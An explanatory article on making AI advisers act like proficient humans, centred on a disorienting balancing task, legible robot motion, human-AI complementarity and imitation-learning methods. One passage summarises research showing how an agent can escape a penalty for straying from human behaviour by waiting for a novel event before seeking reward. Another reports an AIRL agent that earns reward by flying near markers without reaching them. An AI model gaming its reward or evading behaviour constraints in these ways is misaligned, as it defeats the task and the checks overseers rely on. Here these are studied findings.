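# Training AI to Perform Tasks the Way Proficient Humans Do, and What This Does for Human-AI Teams

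## The claim and the balancing task behind it

Human-AI teaming is the study of how people and AI systems do a job together, whether the AI advises the person, shares the controls or works alongside as a partner. Developers usually try to make such an AI as good at the job as possible. Some researchers argue that it should also do the job the way a skilled person does, even if it performs somewhat worse as a result, because people will then understand, trust and use its guidance. Researchers have examined this idea in settings including aircraft control, air traffic control and driving.

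The argument depends on two properties that an AI can have separately. *Proficiency* is how well it does the task by the task's own measures, such as crashes or points. *Behavioural similarity* is how closely its actions match those a person would take in the same situations, whatever the result. A self-driving car that always brakes at the last possible moment, but never hits anything, is highly proficient. Few people drive like that, though, and its passengers would probably be frightened. A car that faithfully copied a learner driver would have high behavioural similarity but low proficiency.

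An AI's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with many settings that are adjusted during training. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty for the results, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that earn more. This can happen without any human involvement, and the resulting policy may or may not resemble human behaviour. *Imitation learning* starts from *demonstrations*, recordings of people doing the task. Some methods copy the recorded actions, while others infer what reward the people were in effect pursuing and train an agent to pursue it. Either way, the policy tends to reproduce the demonstrators' habits, both good and bad.

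The plainest statement of the claim comes from research on spatial disorientation, a leading cause of fatal aircraft accidents. A disoriented pilot has lost an accurate sense of position, motion or attitude. Mannan, Vimal and colleagues (2024), in *Embodying Human-Like Modes of Balance Control Through Human-In-the-Loop Dyadic Learning*, wanted an AI that could detect when a disoriented person was about to lose control and show which way to push the stick. In place of an aircraft, they used a balancing task that a laboratory at Brandeis University had studied for years.

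### The seat and the screen

The laboratory uses a motorised seat, the Multi-Axis Rotation System, whose software makes it behave like an inverted pendulum, a weight above its pivot. The seat balances at only one angle, and from any other angle it falls away faster and faster. The person in the seat holds a joystick, and each push adds to the seat's speed in the direction of the push. A crash occurs when the seat reaches 60 degrees from the balance point on either side. The joystick then stops working, a recorded voice announces the loss of control, and the seat returns to the start at 5 degrees a second, which takes 12 seconds.

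Balancing with the seat upright is hard but learnable. The person tilts from side to side and senses how far through the inner ear and pressure on the skin. In the disorienting version, the person lies face-up and turns like the hand of a clock lying flat on a table. Gravity pulls from the same direction at every angle, so these cues no longer indicate where the balance point is. A blindfold, earplugs and white noise remove most other clues. The person can still sense turning, but this indicates motion and only indirectly position.

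People do badly at the disorienting balancing task. *Crash Prediction Using Deep Learning in a Disorienting Spaceflight Analog Balancing Task* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2022) used recordings of 34 adults who each did forty trials over two days. Ninety per cent reported disorientation, and all of them drifted, rocking back and forth around a point that moved away from the balance point, often until they crashed. In *Vibrotactile feedback as a countermeasure for spatial disorientation* (Vimal, Panic and colleagues, 2023), ten people did the upright version one day and the horizontal version the next. The typical spread of their tilt rose from 9 degrees to 22, and their self-rated confusion about their position from 1.8 to 7.8 out of 10.

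The screen version, the virtual inverted pendulum, needs only a computer and a joystick. A round patch of dots rolls under the same physics and 60-degree limits. In the disorienting mode, half the dots move together from one frame to the next while the other half jump at random, and the halves keep swapping roles. *Bidirectional Human-AI Learning in Real-Time Disoriented Balancing* (Mannan and Krishnaswamy, 2025) reports that people can then tell how fast they are moving but have difficulty telling how far they have fallen from upright.

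Both versions are simpler than flying because they have a single axis and no other traffic. A later experiment from the same laboratory suggests that the single axis matters a great deal. In *Super-additive multi-dimensional self-balancing deficit*, Vimal, DiZio and colleagues (2026) had people balance the upright seat in two directions at once and found that crashes rose by roughly 500 per cent, even though the seat fell more slowly than in the earlier studies. The one-axis task isolates a problem that pilots have, but in an easy form.

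### How fast the seat falls

One equation governs the fall when nobody touches the joystick:

$$\ddot{\theta} = 600^\circ/\text{s}^2 \times \sin\theta$$

Here θ is the tilt away from the balance point, and the left-hand side is the angular acceleration, the rate at which the turning speed grows. At the balance point the sine is zero, so the acceleration is zero. The acceleration is about 10 degrees per second squared at 1 degree of tilt and 104 at 10 degrees.

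Suppose the seat is at rest, 10 degrees off balance, and the person does nothing for 0.4 seconds. (What follows is arithmetic from the equation; nobody measured it.) For small tilts the sine of an angle nearly equals the angle in radians, and the solution is then

$$\theta(t) \approx 10^\circ \times \cosh(3.24\,t)$$

with t in seconds, where 3.24 is the square root of 600 × π/180. At 0.4 seconds this gives 19.6 degrees. Without the shortcut the answer is 19.5. So the tilt has almost doubled, and the seat is now turning at more than 50 degrees a second. Left alone it would reach the crash limit after about 0.8 seconds in all.

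In *Combating Spatial Disorientation in a Dynamic Self-Stabilization Task Using AI Assistants*, Mannan, Hansen and colleagues (2024) assumed this 0.4-second reaction time when they simulated people acting on an AI's suggestions. They considered it fast for an average person but slower than a trained pilot's. In this example, someone who reacts this quickly has used half the available time before their hand moves.

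Wang and colleagues calculated how many crashes could still be prevented after such delays. They took the seat's angle and speed 0.8 seconds before each recorded crash and compared them with limits, measured in earlier work, beyond which no joystick movement can prevent a crash. An immediate response could have prevented 80.7 per cent of the crashes, a response after 0.4 seconds 30.3 per cent, and one after 0.6 seconds 8.5 per cent. They assumed that the alarm was correct and the response right, so real people would prevent fewer. The drop between the last two figures is the important one for an adviser. If a person hesitates for that extra fifth of a second because an arrow seems to point the wrong way, they can no longer prevent most of the crashes that were still avoidable at 0.4 seconds.

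### What good balancers do with the joystick

A push towards the side on which the seat already leans can be a mistake or can help the person balance, depending on which way the seat is moving. If the seat leans right and is falling further right, a push to the right speeds the fall. Researchers call this a *destabilising* movement, in which tilt, motion and push all have the same direction. If the seat leans right but is swinging back towards the balance point, a push to the right is an *anticipatory* movement, which slows the seat and keeps it from overshooting.

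These definitions help to explain why losing the sense of tilt harms performance so much. Someone who only ever pushed against the motion would never make a destabilising movement, but would also never speed up the seat's return to balance. Speeding it up requires pushing with the motion, which helps only if the seat is already moving toward the balance point and destabilises it otherwise. A disoriented person can't tell which is happening, because they can't feel which side of the balance point the seat is on.

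Vimal and colleagues report that about 10 per cent of people's joystick commands across the seat experiments were destabilising. They describe the commands as mostly separate pulses rather than the smooth, proportional corrections of a thermostat or a reflex. Destabilising commands became rarer as the seat neared the crash limit, a pattern typical of decisions under time pressure, so the researchers regard this kind of balancing as a series of quick decisions. The seat's design supports that interpretation, because the joystick moves with the chair and gives the hand no reflex cue.

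Joystick movements become smaller and more intermittent as people become more proficient at balancing or as the task gets easier. Vimal and colleagues gave some of their participants the strategies that successful people had reported in earlier experiments: make small, intermittent deflections, make them smaller near the balance point than far from it, and find the balance point by switching from falling one way to falling the other. A person who cannot feel the tilt can still feel which way the seat begins to fall, and that direction reverses at the balance point. Vimal, DiZio and Lackner (2025), in *The effect of vibrotactile feedback on performance, perception and trust when balancing*, measured the average size of the deflections and the share of time in which the joystick stood idle.

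A perfect performer would go straight to the balance point and stay there, without any of this searching. Standard reinforcement-learned agents learned to do roughly that when Mannan and colleagues trained them in a simulation of the pendulum. These agents receive the exact angle at every instant and act without delay, so they don't need the strategies people use to cope with imprecise sensing and delayed reactions.

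The same study compared a person's joystick movements during 30 seconds of balancing with the movements that two AI models predicted at each moment, and the difference in style was clear. One model was a standard type of reinforcement-learned agent, called DDPG, that could balance the pendulum by itself. It produced long, continuous pushes, which are more typical of poor human balancers. The other, a supervised model trained only to predict human actions, produced small, intermittent pushes much like the person's. On a scale where a full push of the joystick counts as 1, the typical prediction error was 0.803 for the agent and 0.013 for the supervised model.

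That gap probably exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the supervised model also received the person's joystick movements from the preceding fraction of a second, while the agent received only the angle and the speed. With fifty readings a second, the last joystick reading is already a good guess at the next. Still, long pushes and short pulses are different ways of balancing, and both can keep the pendulum up.

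### The claim, and four things it could mean

In their first study, Mannan and colleagues argue that even an AI that can keep its balance should not take over when a pilot is about to crash. They reason that a person has to remain in control because real flight may involve matters that still call for human value judgements, such as how to deal with other vehicles. That person also needs assurance that the AI's signals draw on his or her own ways of balancing. The researchers write that one compelling way to provide this assurance is to have the AI learn the task "not just proficiently, but in the manner of a proficient human".

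Both steps of this argument are open to dispute. Wang and colleagues suggest that an AI might take temporary control when a crash is predicted, because a machine can act at once and so can wait for a more reliable alarm than a person can. When set to catch 95 per cent of crashes, their predictor was right in only about half of its alarms at 0.8 seconds ahead, but in 92 per cent at 0.4 seconds ahead. The appeal to value judgements is a weak objection to a takeover that lasts half a second, but a much stronger one to AI control during the rest of the flight, when an adviser would give most of its advice. Pilots appear open to some kind of help. Those in the study by Dixon, Clark and Endsley (2025) regarded real-time systems for detecting disorientation and aiding the pilot as acceptable, with reservations about how well the detection would perform and what would happen to the data.

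The step from a person in control to a human-like AI is the weaker one, because people can also get assurance from things that are not human-like. Vimal and colleagues strapped small vibrating devices to people's arms to signal how far the seat had tilted and to which side. The vibrations do not resemble human balancing, yet the two groups who used them rated their trust in the cues at 84 and 92 per cent on average.

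The same experiment shows that a good adviser needs more than its user's trust. Ninety per cent of the people with buzzers said the cues disagreed with their own sense of where they were. The cues reduced crashes, but the group without special training barely improved with practice, and the researchers concluded that these people trusted the cues but could not rely on them. In the 2025 experiment by Vimal and colleagues, reported trust stayed at 80 to 85 per cent while balancing worsened as the cues from gravity weakened.

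In their follow-up study, Mannan and colleagues turned the claim into the hypothesis that disoriented people will be "more receptive" to help from an AI with a more human-like strategy, even when that strategy is objectively worse. Receptiveness could mean several things, so the claim is testable only when split into four separate claims.

One claim is that people understand a human-like AI better, meaning they can predict what it will do or see why it does it. The balancing study's closest measure of this was how often people pushed one way while the AI pushed the other. This measure is imperfect, since a person can understand an adviser and still disagree with it.

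Another claim is that people *report more trust* in it. A questionnaire can establish this, as far as people know their own attitudes.

Whether people *follow* the advice more is a separate question. The task is too fast for anyone to observe directly whether a push was a response to advice, so the follow-up study counted a suggestion as followed if the person pushed in the suggested direction within 0.45 seconds. This rule also counts pushes the person would have made anyway.

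Finally, the *team may perform better*, with fewer crashes, fewer destabilising movements and less time far from the balance point. This is the outcome that would matter in an aircraft, and it can occur without the others. In the follow-up study, the reinforcement-learned assistants were more effective overall, but people trusted them less.

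## Theory: why similarity should help a team, and when it should not

### Predicting a partner

A human-like AI should help a team if people predict its actions the way they predict each other's. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs can each guess what the other is about to do by asking what they would do in the other's place. When they guess right, they don't have to stop and explain, and they seldom pull in opposite directions. People could likewise predict an AI that acts as they would, so they would need fewer explanations from it and have fewer conflicts with it. In the balancing task, this would save time because a person could push without hesitating when the arrow points the way they half expected.

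Research on human teams supports part of this argument. In the early 1990s the psychologists Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse proposed that expert teams can coordinate with little talk because their members have *shared mental models*, meaning overlapping knowledge of the equipment, the task, the way the team works and what each member is likely to do. In this theory, coordination depends on accurate expectations, and similar behaviour is only one source of them. A surgeon and an anaesthetist do different things during an operation, but each can anticipate the other because they have trained for it and worked together. People could likewise learn to predict an AI whose methods are nothing like their own.

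### Predictable and legible movement

Robotics researchers have studied the link between prediction and teamwork more precisely. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of a movement and shows that they can conflict. A movement is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly and confidently infer it from the movement.

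A fuller account followed from Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. They assume that an observer expects the robot to be efficient, in the sense of keeping some cost low, such as the length of its path. The most predictable path is then the cheapest one. An observer who has seen only part of the path judges each possible goal by how efficiently the robot would be reaching it:

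$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\big(-C - V_G(Q)\big)}{\exp\big(-V_G(S)\big)}\;P(G)$$

C is the cost of the path so far, S is the start, Q is the robot's current position, and V_G is the lowest possible cost of reaching goal G from a given point. P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand.

An invented example shows why the two properties conflict. Suppose two cups stand 20 centimetres apart, 40 centimetres in front of a robot's hand and equally far to its left and right. The cost in the formula is the path length in units of 10 centimetres, and both cups seem equally likely at first. The robot is reaching for the right-hand cup. If its hand moves straight towards the cup, the formula gives that cup a probability of 61 per cent at the halfway point. If the hand swings out to the right, so that halfway there it is 15 centimetres to the right of its starting line instead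 of 5, the probability is 76 per cent. The second path reveals the goal better, but it is 11 per cent longer, and a person reaching for a cup alone would have no reason to take it.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested this on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human actor. Some viewers had to stop the video as soon as they knew which object the hand or dot was heading for. On a score that combined speed with correctness, the legible movements averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, a small but statistically significant effect. The effect was weaker for the human actor, and the researchers suspect this is because viewers have firm expectations of human movement and lose confidence when a person departs from them even slightly. If so, a robot that looks and moves like a person may have less freedom to exaggerate its movements.

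Exaggeration also stops helping at some point. In another test with the dot, viewers who saw the most exaggerated path were more likely to think the dot was heading for neither object than viewers who saw a moderately exaggerated one. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far a legible path may stray from the expected one.

Their results for HERB raise a doubt about the first step of the prediction argument. Viewers expected the dot and the human actor to go straight to the object, but many did not expect this of the robot. Five more people, asked what they expected and why, gave five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another thought the robot would move one joint at a time. These people considered what they took to be the robot's limitations as well as what they would do themselves, so an AI that copied human movement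 exactly could still surprise them. The researchers suggest that people might also learn a robot's habits over time, but in their preliminary results this worked only partly, and worse for less natural movements.

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested the idea in real teamwork instead of videos. Eighteen people prepared tea orders with a robot, which reached for one of several coloured cups while the person worked out which cup it was and fetched the matching ingredients. When the cups were close together, people identified the correct cup in a third less time with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. The whole order did not take significantly less time, partly because some people looked back to check their guess. When the cups were far apart, the two kinds of motion worked equally well.

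Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as *more* predictable than the predictable one. In a follow-up study, sixteen people only watched videos and did not have to guess the robot's goal. They chose the predictable motion as the one they expected about 70 per cent of the time. Dragan and colleagues conclude that people come to believe they expected whatever was easy to work with. When a study uses a questionnaire to find out whether people can predict an AI, the answers may therefore partly reflect how well the work went.

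### When a copy is no help

An AI adviser can improve a person's decisions only where the person would otherwise go wrong. An AI that closely copies the person makes the same mistakes, so it confirms them instead of correcting them. Researchers use *complementarity* to mean the gain a team makes because the AI and the person err in different places, and similarity tends to reduce that gain.

A simple model puts the two considerations together. Suppose a person takes the wrong action a share e of the time. The AI would correct a share c of these errors, and the person follows those corrections a share f of the time. The AI also recommends a wrong action in a share h of the cases in which the person was right, and the person follows that bad advice a share g of the time. The team's share of right actions then exceeds the person's own by

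$$\text{gain} = e\,c\,f - (1-e)\,h\,g$$

In this invented example, a person is wrong 30 per cent of the time (e = 0.3), and neither of two AIs ever gives bad advice (h = 0). An optimal AI's advice would correct 95 per cent of the person's errors, but the person follows it only half the time because it seems strange. Its gain is 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.1425. A human-like AI's advice would correct only half of the errors, but the person follows it 80 per cent of the time. Its gain is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12. To match the optimal AI, the human-like AI would need the person to follow 95 per cent of its corrections. If its advice would correct less than 47.5 per cent of the errors, it couldn't match the optimal AI even if the person followed every correction.

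Bad advice can reverse this result. The standard reinforcement-learned agents in the balancing studies act without delay, so a push that suits one of them may be destabilising by the time a person makes it. If this happens in a tenth of the cases where the person was right, and people follow bad advice as often as good, the optimal AI loses 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.035. Its gain is then 0.1075, below the human-like AI's 0.12. But people follow the human-like AI more readily, so each piece of bad advice from it does more harm. If it gave bad advice in just 3 per cent of the cases where the person was right, its gain would fall to about 0.103 and the optimal AI would be ahead again. Which AI helps more therefore depends on quantities that only experiments with people can measure.

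In the model, an exact copy of the user would bring zero gain, however much the user trusts it, because it would correct none of the user's errors and oppose none of the right actions. A copy of a *proficient* person is a better adviser because it can correct the user's errors that a proficient person would avoid. Errors that everyone makes would remain. For example, all the participants in Wang and colleagues' study drifted when they balanced lying down, so an AI trained to copy the best of them might well learn to drift too, unless its exact reading of the angle or some other part of its training prevented this.

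### Aligning and complementing at once

The formula treats f as a fixed number, but how often people follow an AI probably depends on how it has behaved before. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, built a model around this. They divide decisions into those on which the person feels confident and those on which the person feels unsure. Confident people ignore the AI and keep their own judgement. Unsure people follow it with probability r, which equals one minus the rate at which the AI disagrees with them on the *confident* decisions. An AI that contradicts someone on a fifth of these will therefore have its advice followed on 80 per cent of the unsure ones. The share of decisions that the team gets wrong is

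$$\text{team error} = E_a + r\,M_c + (1-r)\,E_c$$

where E_a is the person's errors on confident decisions, E_c is the person's errors on unsure ones, and M_c is the errors that the AI would make on the unsure ones.

In this model, the AI loses a confident person's trust when it disagrees with them, whether or not they were right. It also gains nothing by correcting a confident error, because the person ignores the correction. So the best strategy is to agree with people where they are sure and be accurate where they aren't. Amin and colleagues call the first goal alignment and the second complementarity. Alignment in their sense is about whether the AI gives the same *answers* as its user. Air traffic control researchers have studied a related idea called strategic conformance, which is about whether an automated adviser solves a problem the same way as its user.

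The main theorem in the paper concerns an AI that has to pursue both goals with one set of adjustable settings. Let T be the extra error on unsure decisions that the AI incurs for each unit of disagreement it removes on confident ones, when its developers adjust the settings in whatever direction reduces disagreement fastest. Then

$$T \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_r}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{d_c}{d_a}\cdot(-\cos\varphi)$$

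The distances d_a and d_c measure how far the settings are from the best ones for alignment and for complementarity. The angle φ lies between the directions in which the two kinds of error rise most steeply, λ_r measures how sharply the two errors curve relative to each other, and κ is 2α − 1, where α is the person's accuracy when confident. Lowering α from 0.9 to 0.55 reduces κ from 0.8 to 0.1, which makes the lower limit on the cost eight times as high. As the settings approach the best ones for alignment, d_a shrinks to zero and the cost grows without limit, as long as the two goals still conflict. If they don't, the theorem gives no useful limit.

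Amin and colleagues conclude that a single model is not enough, which goes somewhat further than their mathematics supports. Near the best settings for any goal, further changes bring tiny gains towards it, but the harm to a competing goal does not shrink in the same way. The ratio of harm to gain would therefore become very large for almost any pair of conflicting goals. The proof also covers only simple models, such as logistic regression, which have limited ability to behave differently in different cases. A large neural network that could recognise which decisions make people unsure might learn to agree with people on one kind of decision and be accurate on the other.

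Their remedy is to train two models and switch between them. One, the aligned model, learns to reproduce people's judgements on decisions they are confident about, and the other learns the true answers on the rest. The system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident, so it doesn't need to measure the person's confidence. Amin and colleagues prove that this rule does nearly as well as sorting decisions perfectly by the person's confidence, provided two conditions hold. The aligned model must always be the more confident of the two when the person is confident, and it must be almost as accurate as the other model on any decision where it is more confident but the person is unsure. The expected advantage over a single model is largest when confident and unsure decisions are about equally common.

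They first tested the system on made-up college admissions, where the gains varied as the theory predicted. They then tested it on photographs of five everyday objects and five dog breeds. People usually recognise a parachute with confidence but have trouble telling an Australian terrier from similar dogs. The researchers collected 4,644 human answers on 500 photographs and used them to simulate a person's answers and confidence on 4,054 test photographs. They stopped training each AI early, at about human accuracy, so that the person could still contribute. The simulated person alone was right 65.1 per cent of the time.

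| Adviser | Adviser alone, % right | Person with adviser, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI, trained for its own accuracy | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Aligned AI | 61.7 | 60.7 |
| Complementary AI | 61.0 | 70.0 |
| Single AI trained for team accuracy | 65.0 | 70.9 |
| Two models with switching | 82.6 | 75.1 |

The aligned AI made the team worse than the person alone. People had come to follow it often on pictures they found easy, and they then followed it on the dogs, which its training had largely neglected. The complementary AI was no more accurate on its own, but its errors did less harm to the team. These results favour using similarity selectively over treating it as a goal in itself.

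No live person took part in the team decisions, though. The researchers programmed the simulated people to trust the AI in proportion to its agreement with them, so the test shows how well the remedy works if real people behave the same way. The remedy also has a drawback for a task like flying, where a disoriented pilot may be confident but wrong about which way the aircraft is turning. An adviser of this kind would agree with him to keep his trust for later.

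### How combinations of people and AI have performed

In the last row of the table, the two-model system was right 82.6 per cent of the time by itself, and adding a person reduced this to 75.1 per cent. The invented example has the same problem. The optimal AI there would be right 98.5 per cent of the time if it acted on its own advice, while the person it advises is right 84.25 per cent of the time.

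Real experiments often turn out this way. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference in standard deviations so that results from unlike tasks could be compared. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect, but they did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.23.

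The average combines gains and losses. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design and equally accurate AIs for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to believe the AI. In terms of the gain formula, such people often follow good corrections and seldom follow bad ones. Changing the AI's style so that people merely followed everything more often would not have the same effect.

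The effect also depended on the kind of task. Human-AI combinations lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose among fixed options, which accounted for about 85 per cent of the results. They gained 0.19 on open-ended tasks such as writing or making images, but with only 34 results, the true gain could be zero. Deciding when and which way to push a joystick looks more like choosing among fixed options.

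Many of the experiments tried to help people use the AI well by showing them an explanation of its advice or a figure for its confidence. Neither significantly changed how the combination performed. Understanding an AI's reasons may therefore be less closely connected to working well with it than the prediction argument requires. However, Vaccaro and colleagues did not compare AIs by how closely they resembled people, and reading an explanation is different from grasping an arrow in a fraction of a second. The results also varied greatly between experiments, and the features the researchers examined account for only part of that variation.

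If an AI balances better than a disoriented person, adding the person would tend to lower performance, which strengthens the case for letting the AI take over, at least briefly. Mannan and colleagues reject a takeover for reasons other than performance. If they are right, the useful comparison is between the team and the person alone. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that comparison for work that cannot be fully automated for legal, ethical or safety reasons. AI advice usually helps by that standard, but it is still unclear whether human-like advice helps more than other kinds.

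### Similarity as a safety measure

Another argument for similarity doesn't depend on teamwork. An AI that acts much as people do should stay within what people can foresee, and so shouldn't find some disastrous way of earning its reward. Developers can pursue this by adding a penalty for straying from a model of human behaviour, which is large when the AI favours actions that the model rates as very unlikely. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, object that the penalty measures the distance to a *prediction* of what people would do, and that a careful predictor can rule out very little in unfamiliar situations. It has to give some probability to people behaving as usual until some new kind of event occurs and then doing whatever earns the most reward. An AI can wait for such an event and then seek reward in the same way with little penalty. Cohen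 and colleagues prove that, for an idealised predictor, the penalty for nearly optimal reward-seeking after a new event stays below a limit that depends mainly on how briefly the event and the reward can be described. More recordings of human behaviour help only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened before, which they do extremely slowly. When the researchers trained a language model under such a penalty, it exploited the probability that the predictor still gave to simple behaviour, with results that they describe as bad but not catastrophic. They propose a predictor that requests human help when its predictions are uncertain, although nobody yet has a practical way to test this. The objection matters most for AIs that have many possible actions and meet many new situations, and less for an adviser that can only suggest pushing left or right, because it has few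 ways to do something that no person would.

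## How an AI is trained to act like a person

Developers can make an AI resemble people in four main ways. Two are kinds of imitation learning, in which the AI either copies people's actions or infers their aims. Developers can also reward the AI for results while penalising departures from human habits, or let people correct it as it works. The balancing studies used every approach except the penalty, which researchers have tested mainly in games.

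### Copying recorded actions

Behaviour cloning treats human behaviour as a prediction problem. Each training example pairs an observation x, such as the pendulum's angle and speed, with the action a that a person took next. The network π predicts an action, and training adjusts its settings to make the average cost of its errors as small as possible:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(\pi(x_i) - a_i\big)$$

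The function ℓ assigns a penalty to each error. For the balancing networks, *Real-Time AI Assistance for Disorienting Control Tasks* (Mannan, 2026) used the Huber loss, which is half the square of the error for errors up to 1 and grows linearly beyond that. Since a full push counts as 1, nearly all errors fall in the squared part.

Squared error suits smooth behaviour better than behaviour that comes in pulses. Suppose that good balancers, at a certain angle and speed, give a full push one time in five and otherwise leave the joystick alone. The cheapest prediction is then the average, a steady push of 0.2, which none of them ever made. Two of the cloned networks may show this effect. They saw only the current angle and speed and learned from four proficient balancers. They never crashed when they controlled the pendulum by themselves, but their average push was just 0.03. (A well-balanced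 pendulum also needs little pushing, so averaging may not be the whole reason.)

A window of recent history can help preserve the pulses, because it shows whether a person is in the middle of a push. Mannan and colleagues gave most of their networks the past 0.2, 0.3 or 0.5 seconds of angles, speeds and joystick positions. At 50 readings a second, the shortest window holds about ten readings of each.

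The window creates a different problem, because a network can predict well just by repeating the last joystick position. In a recording, that position came from a person watching the pendulum, but when the network is in control, it is the network's own output, so the network may keep repeating a mistake. Mannan saw this clearly in a large transformer, the type of network behind language models. It kept making tiny pushes even as the pendulum fell, and after it accepted another AI's suggestion, its next pushes stayed close to the suggested size.

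A clone can also fail when it meets situations that its data doesn't cover. Proficient people seldom let the pendulum get far from balance at high speed, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A small error takes the clone into a slightly unfamiliar situation, where it predicts less well and makes a larger error. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that if a clone errs with probability ε at each step in familiar situations, and one error can leave it making errors for the rest of the task, its expected number of errors over T steps can grow in proportion to εT². Doubling the length of a task can therefore quadruple the number of errors. At 50 decisions a second, a 30-second balancing trial has 1,500 decisions, and a clone with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each decision has only a 22 per cent chance of finishing without an error.

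The balancing networks' results fit this account. Mannan had each network control the pendulum alone for three 30-second trials. Of the 18 cloned networks with a window, 16 crashed at least three times, and the worst crashed 28 times. None of the five without a window crashed. The two windowed networks that didn't crash had been trained to predict the joystick position a tenth of a second ahead instead of the next reading, which makes repetition a less accurate guess. However, two others trained that way did crash. Some of the crashes may have been copied from people, who also crash, but this can't explain all of them, because the networks without a window learned from the same people and didn't crash.

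### Inferring what people were trying to do

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) avoids some of these problems by having the AI practise. It trains two networks against each other. The *agent* acts in a simulation, and the *discriminator* looks at situations and actions and estimates whether each came from the agent or from a human demonstrator. The discriminator has a special form:

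$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

D is the estimated probability that a person took action a in situation s, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes it. The discriminator learns only the score f, which comes to be high for actions typical of people. The agent then receives the reward

$$\log D - \log(1-D) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Suppose demonstrators push left 50 per cent of the time in some situation, and the agent does so 20 per cent of the time. A discriminator trained perfectly on equal numbers of examples from both gives a left push a reward of log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92, so the agent learns to push left more often. If the agent pushed left 80 per cent of the time, the reward would be about −0.47 and it would learn to do so less often. The two networks train in turn until the discriminator can tell the agent from the demonstrators no better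 than chance.

At that point, e raised to the power f equals the agent's own probabilities, so f merely describes how people act. To get at what they want, the method splits f into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

Here s′ is the next situation and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. The function h measures how promising a situation is, and g is the recovered reward. Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine, who introduced AIRL, showed that g matches the demonstrators' true reward up to a constant under certain conditions, including that the true reward depends only on the situation. This condition fails for someone who wants to balance with small pushes, because their reward also depends on the action.

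Because the agent practises in the simulation, it gets into trouble and learns to recover, which a clone has no chance to do. In the balancing work, the AIRL agent learned from the same four proficient people as the two simple clones, and also practised for 300,000 steps. It never crashed when working alone, but it held the pendulum almost still, about 8 degrees from the balance point, at an average speed of 1 degree a second. The network that the researchers chose as their stand-in for a good human balancer averaged 53 degrees a second. AIRL seems to have learned the people's aim of staying up but not their rocking and searching. Its behaviour when alone gives little support for Mannan and colleagues' description of its strategy as more human-like than that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

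AIRL can also learn the wrong goal, since many different rewards are consistent with the same recordings. Mannan used it to retrain an agent for a flight simulator in which a pilot steers a plane through a series of markers in a fixed order. The simulator's own reward depends partly on how close the plane is to the next marker. One version of the agent was retrained on every flight that people had made with AI guidance, including crashes. It earned an average reward of 310, compared with 282 for the original agent, but collected no markers in a five-minute test, while the original collected 30. According to Mannan, it had learned to earn reward by flying near the markers without reaching them. The difference in reward was small relative to the variation between flights, but Mannan had at first intended to choose the new agent by average reward, which would have selected this version.

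### Rewarding results while staying close to people

Human-anchored reinforcement learning starts from a clone and improves on it. Let τ(a) be the probability that the clone gives to action a, and let Q(a) be the action's value, meaning the total reward that the agent can expect after taking it. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

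The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much π differs from the human model, and λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference.

The solution takes only a few steps. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the agent can raise one only by lowering another. At the best policy no such shift brings a gain, which means that a little extra probability must be worth the same on every action. Differentiating with respect to π(a) gives

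$$Q(a) - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)} - \lambda = \text{constant}$$

and solving for π(a) gives

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \tau(a)\,\exp\!\big(Q(a)/\lambda\big)$$

The agent therefore starts with the human probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the action's value. Suppose people choose A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, but A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. With λ at 4, the agent chooses B 35.5 per cent of the time, slightly more often than people do. With λ at 1 it chooses B 54 per cent of the time, and with λ at 0.25, 96 per cent.

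This formula keeps harmless habits and removes very harmful ones. If B were worth only 0.1 more than A, then at λ = 1 its share would rise from 30 to just 32 per cent. This is attractive in an adviser, because the agent departs from what people expect mainly where their habit makes results much worse.

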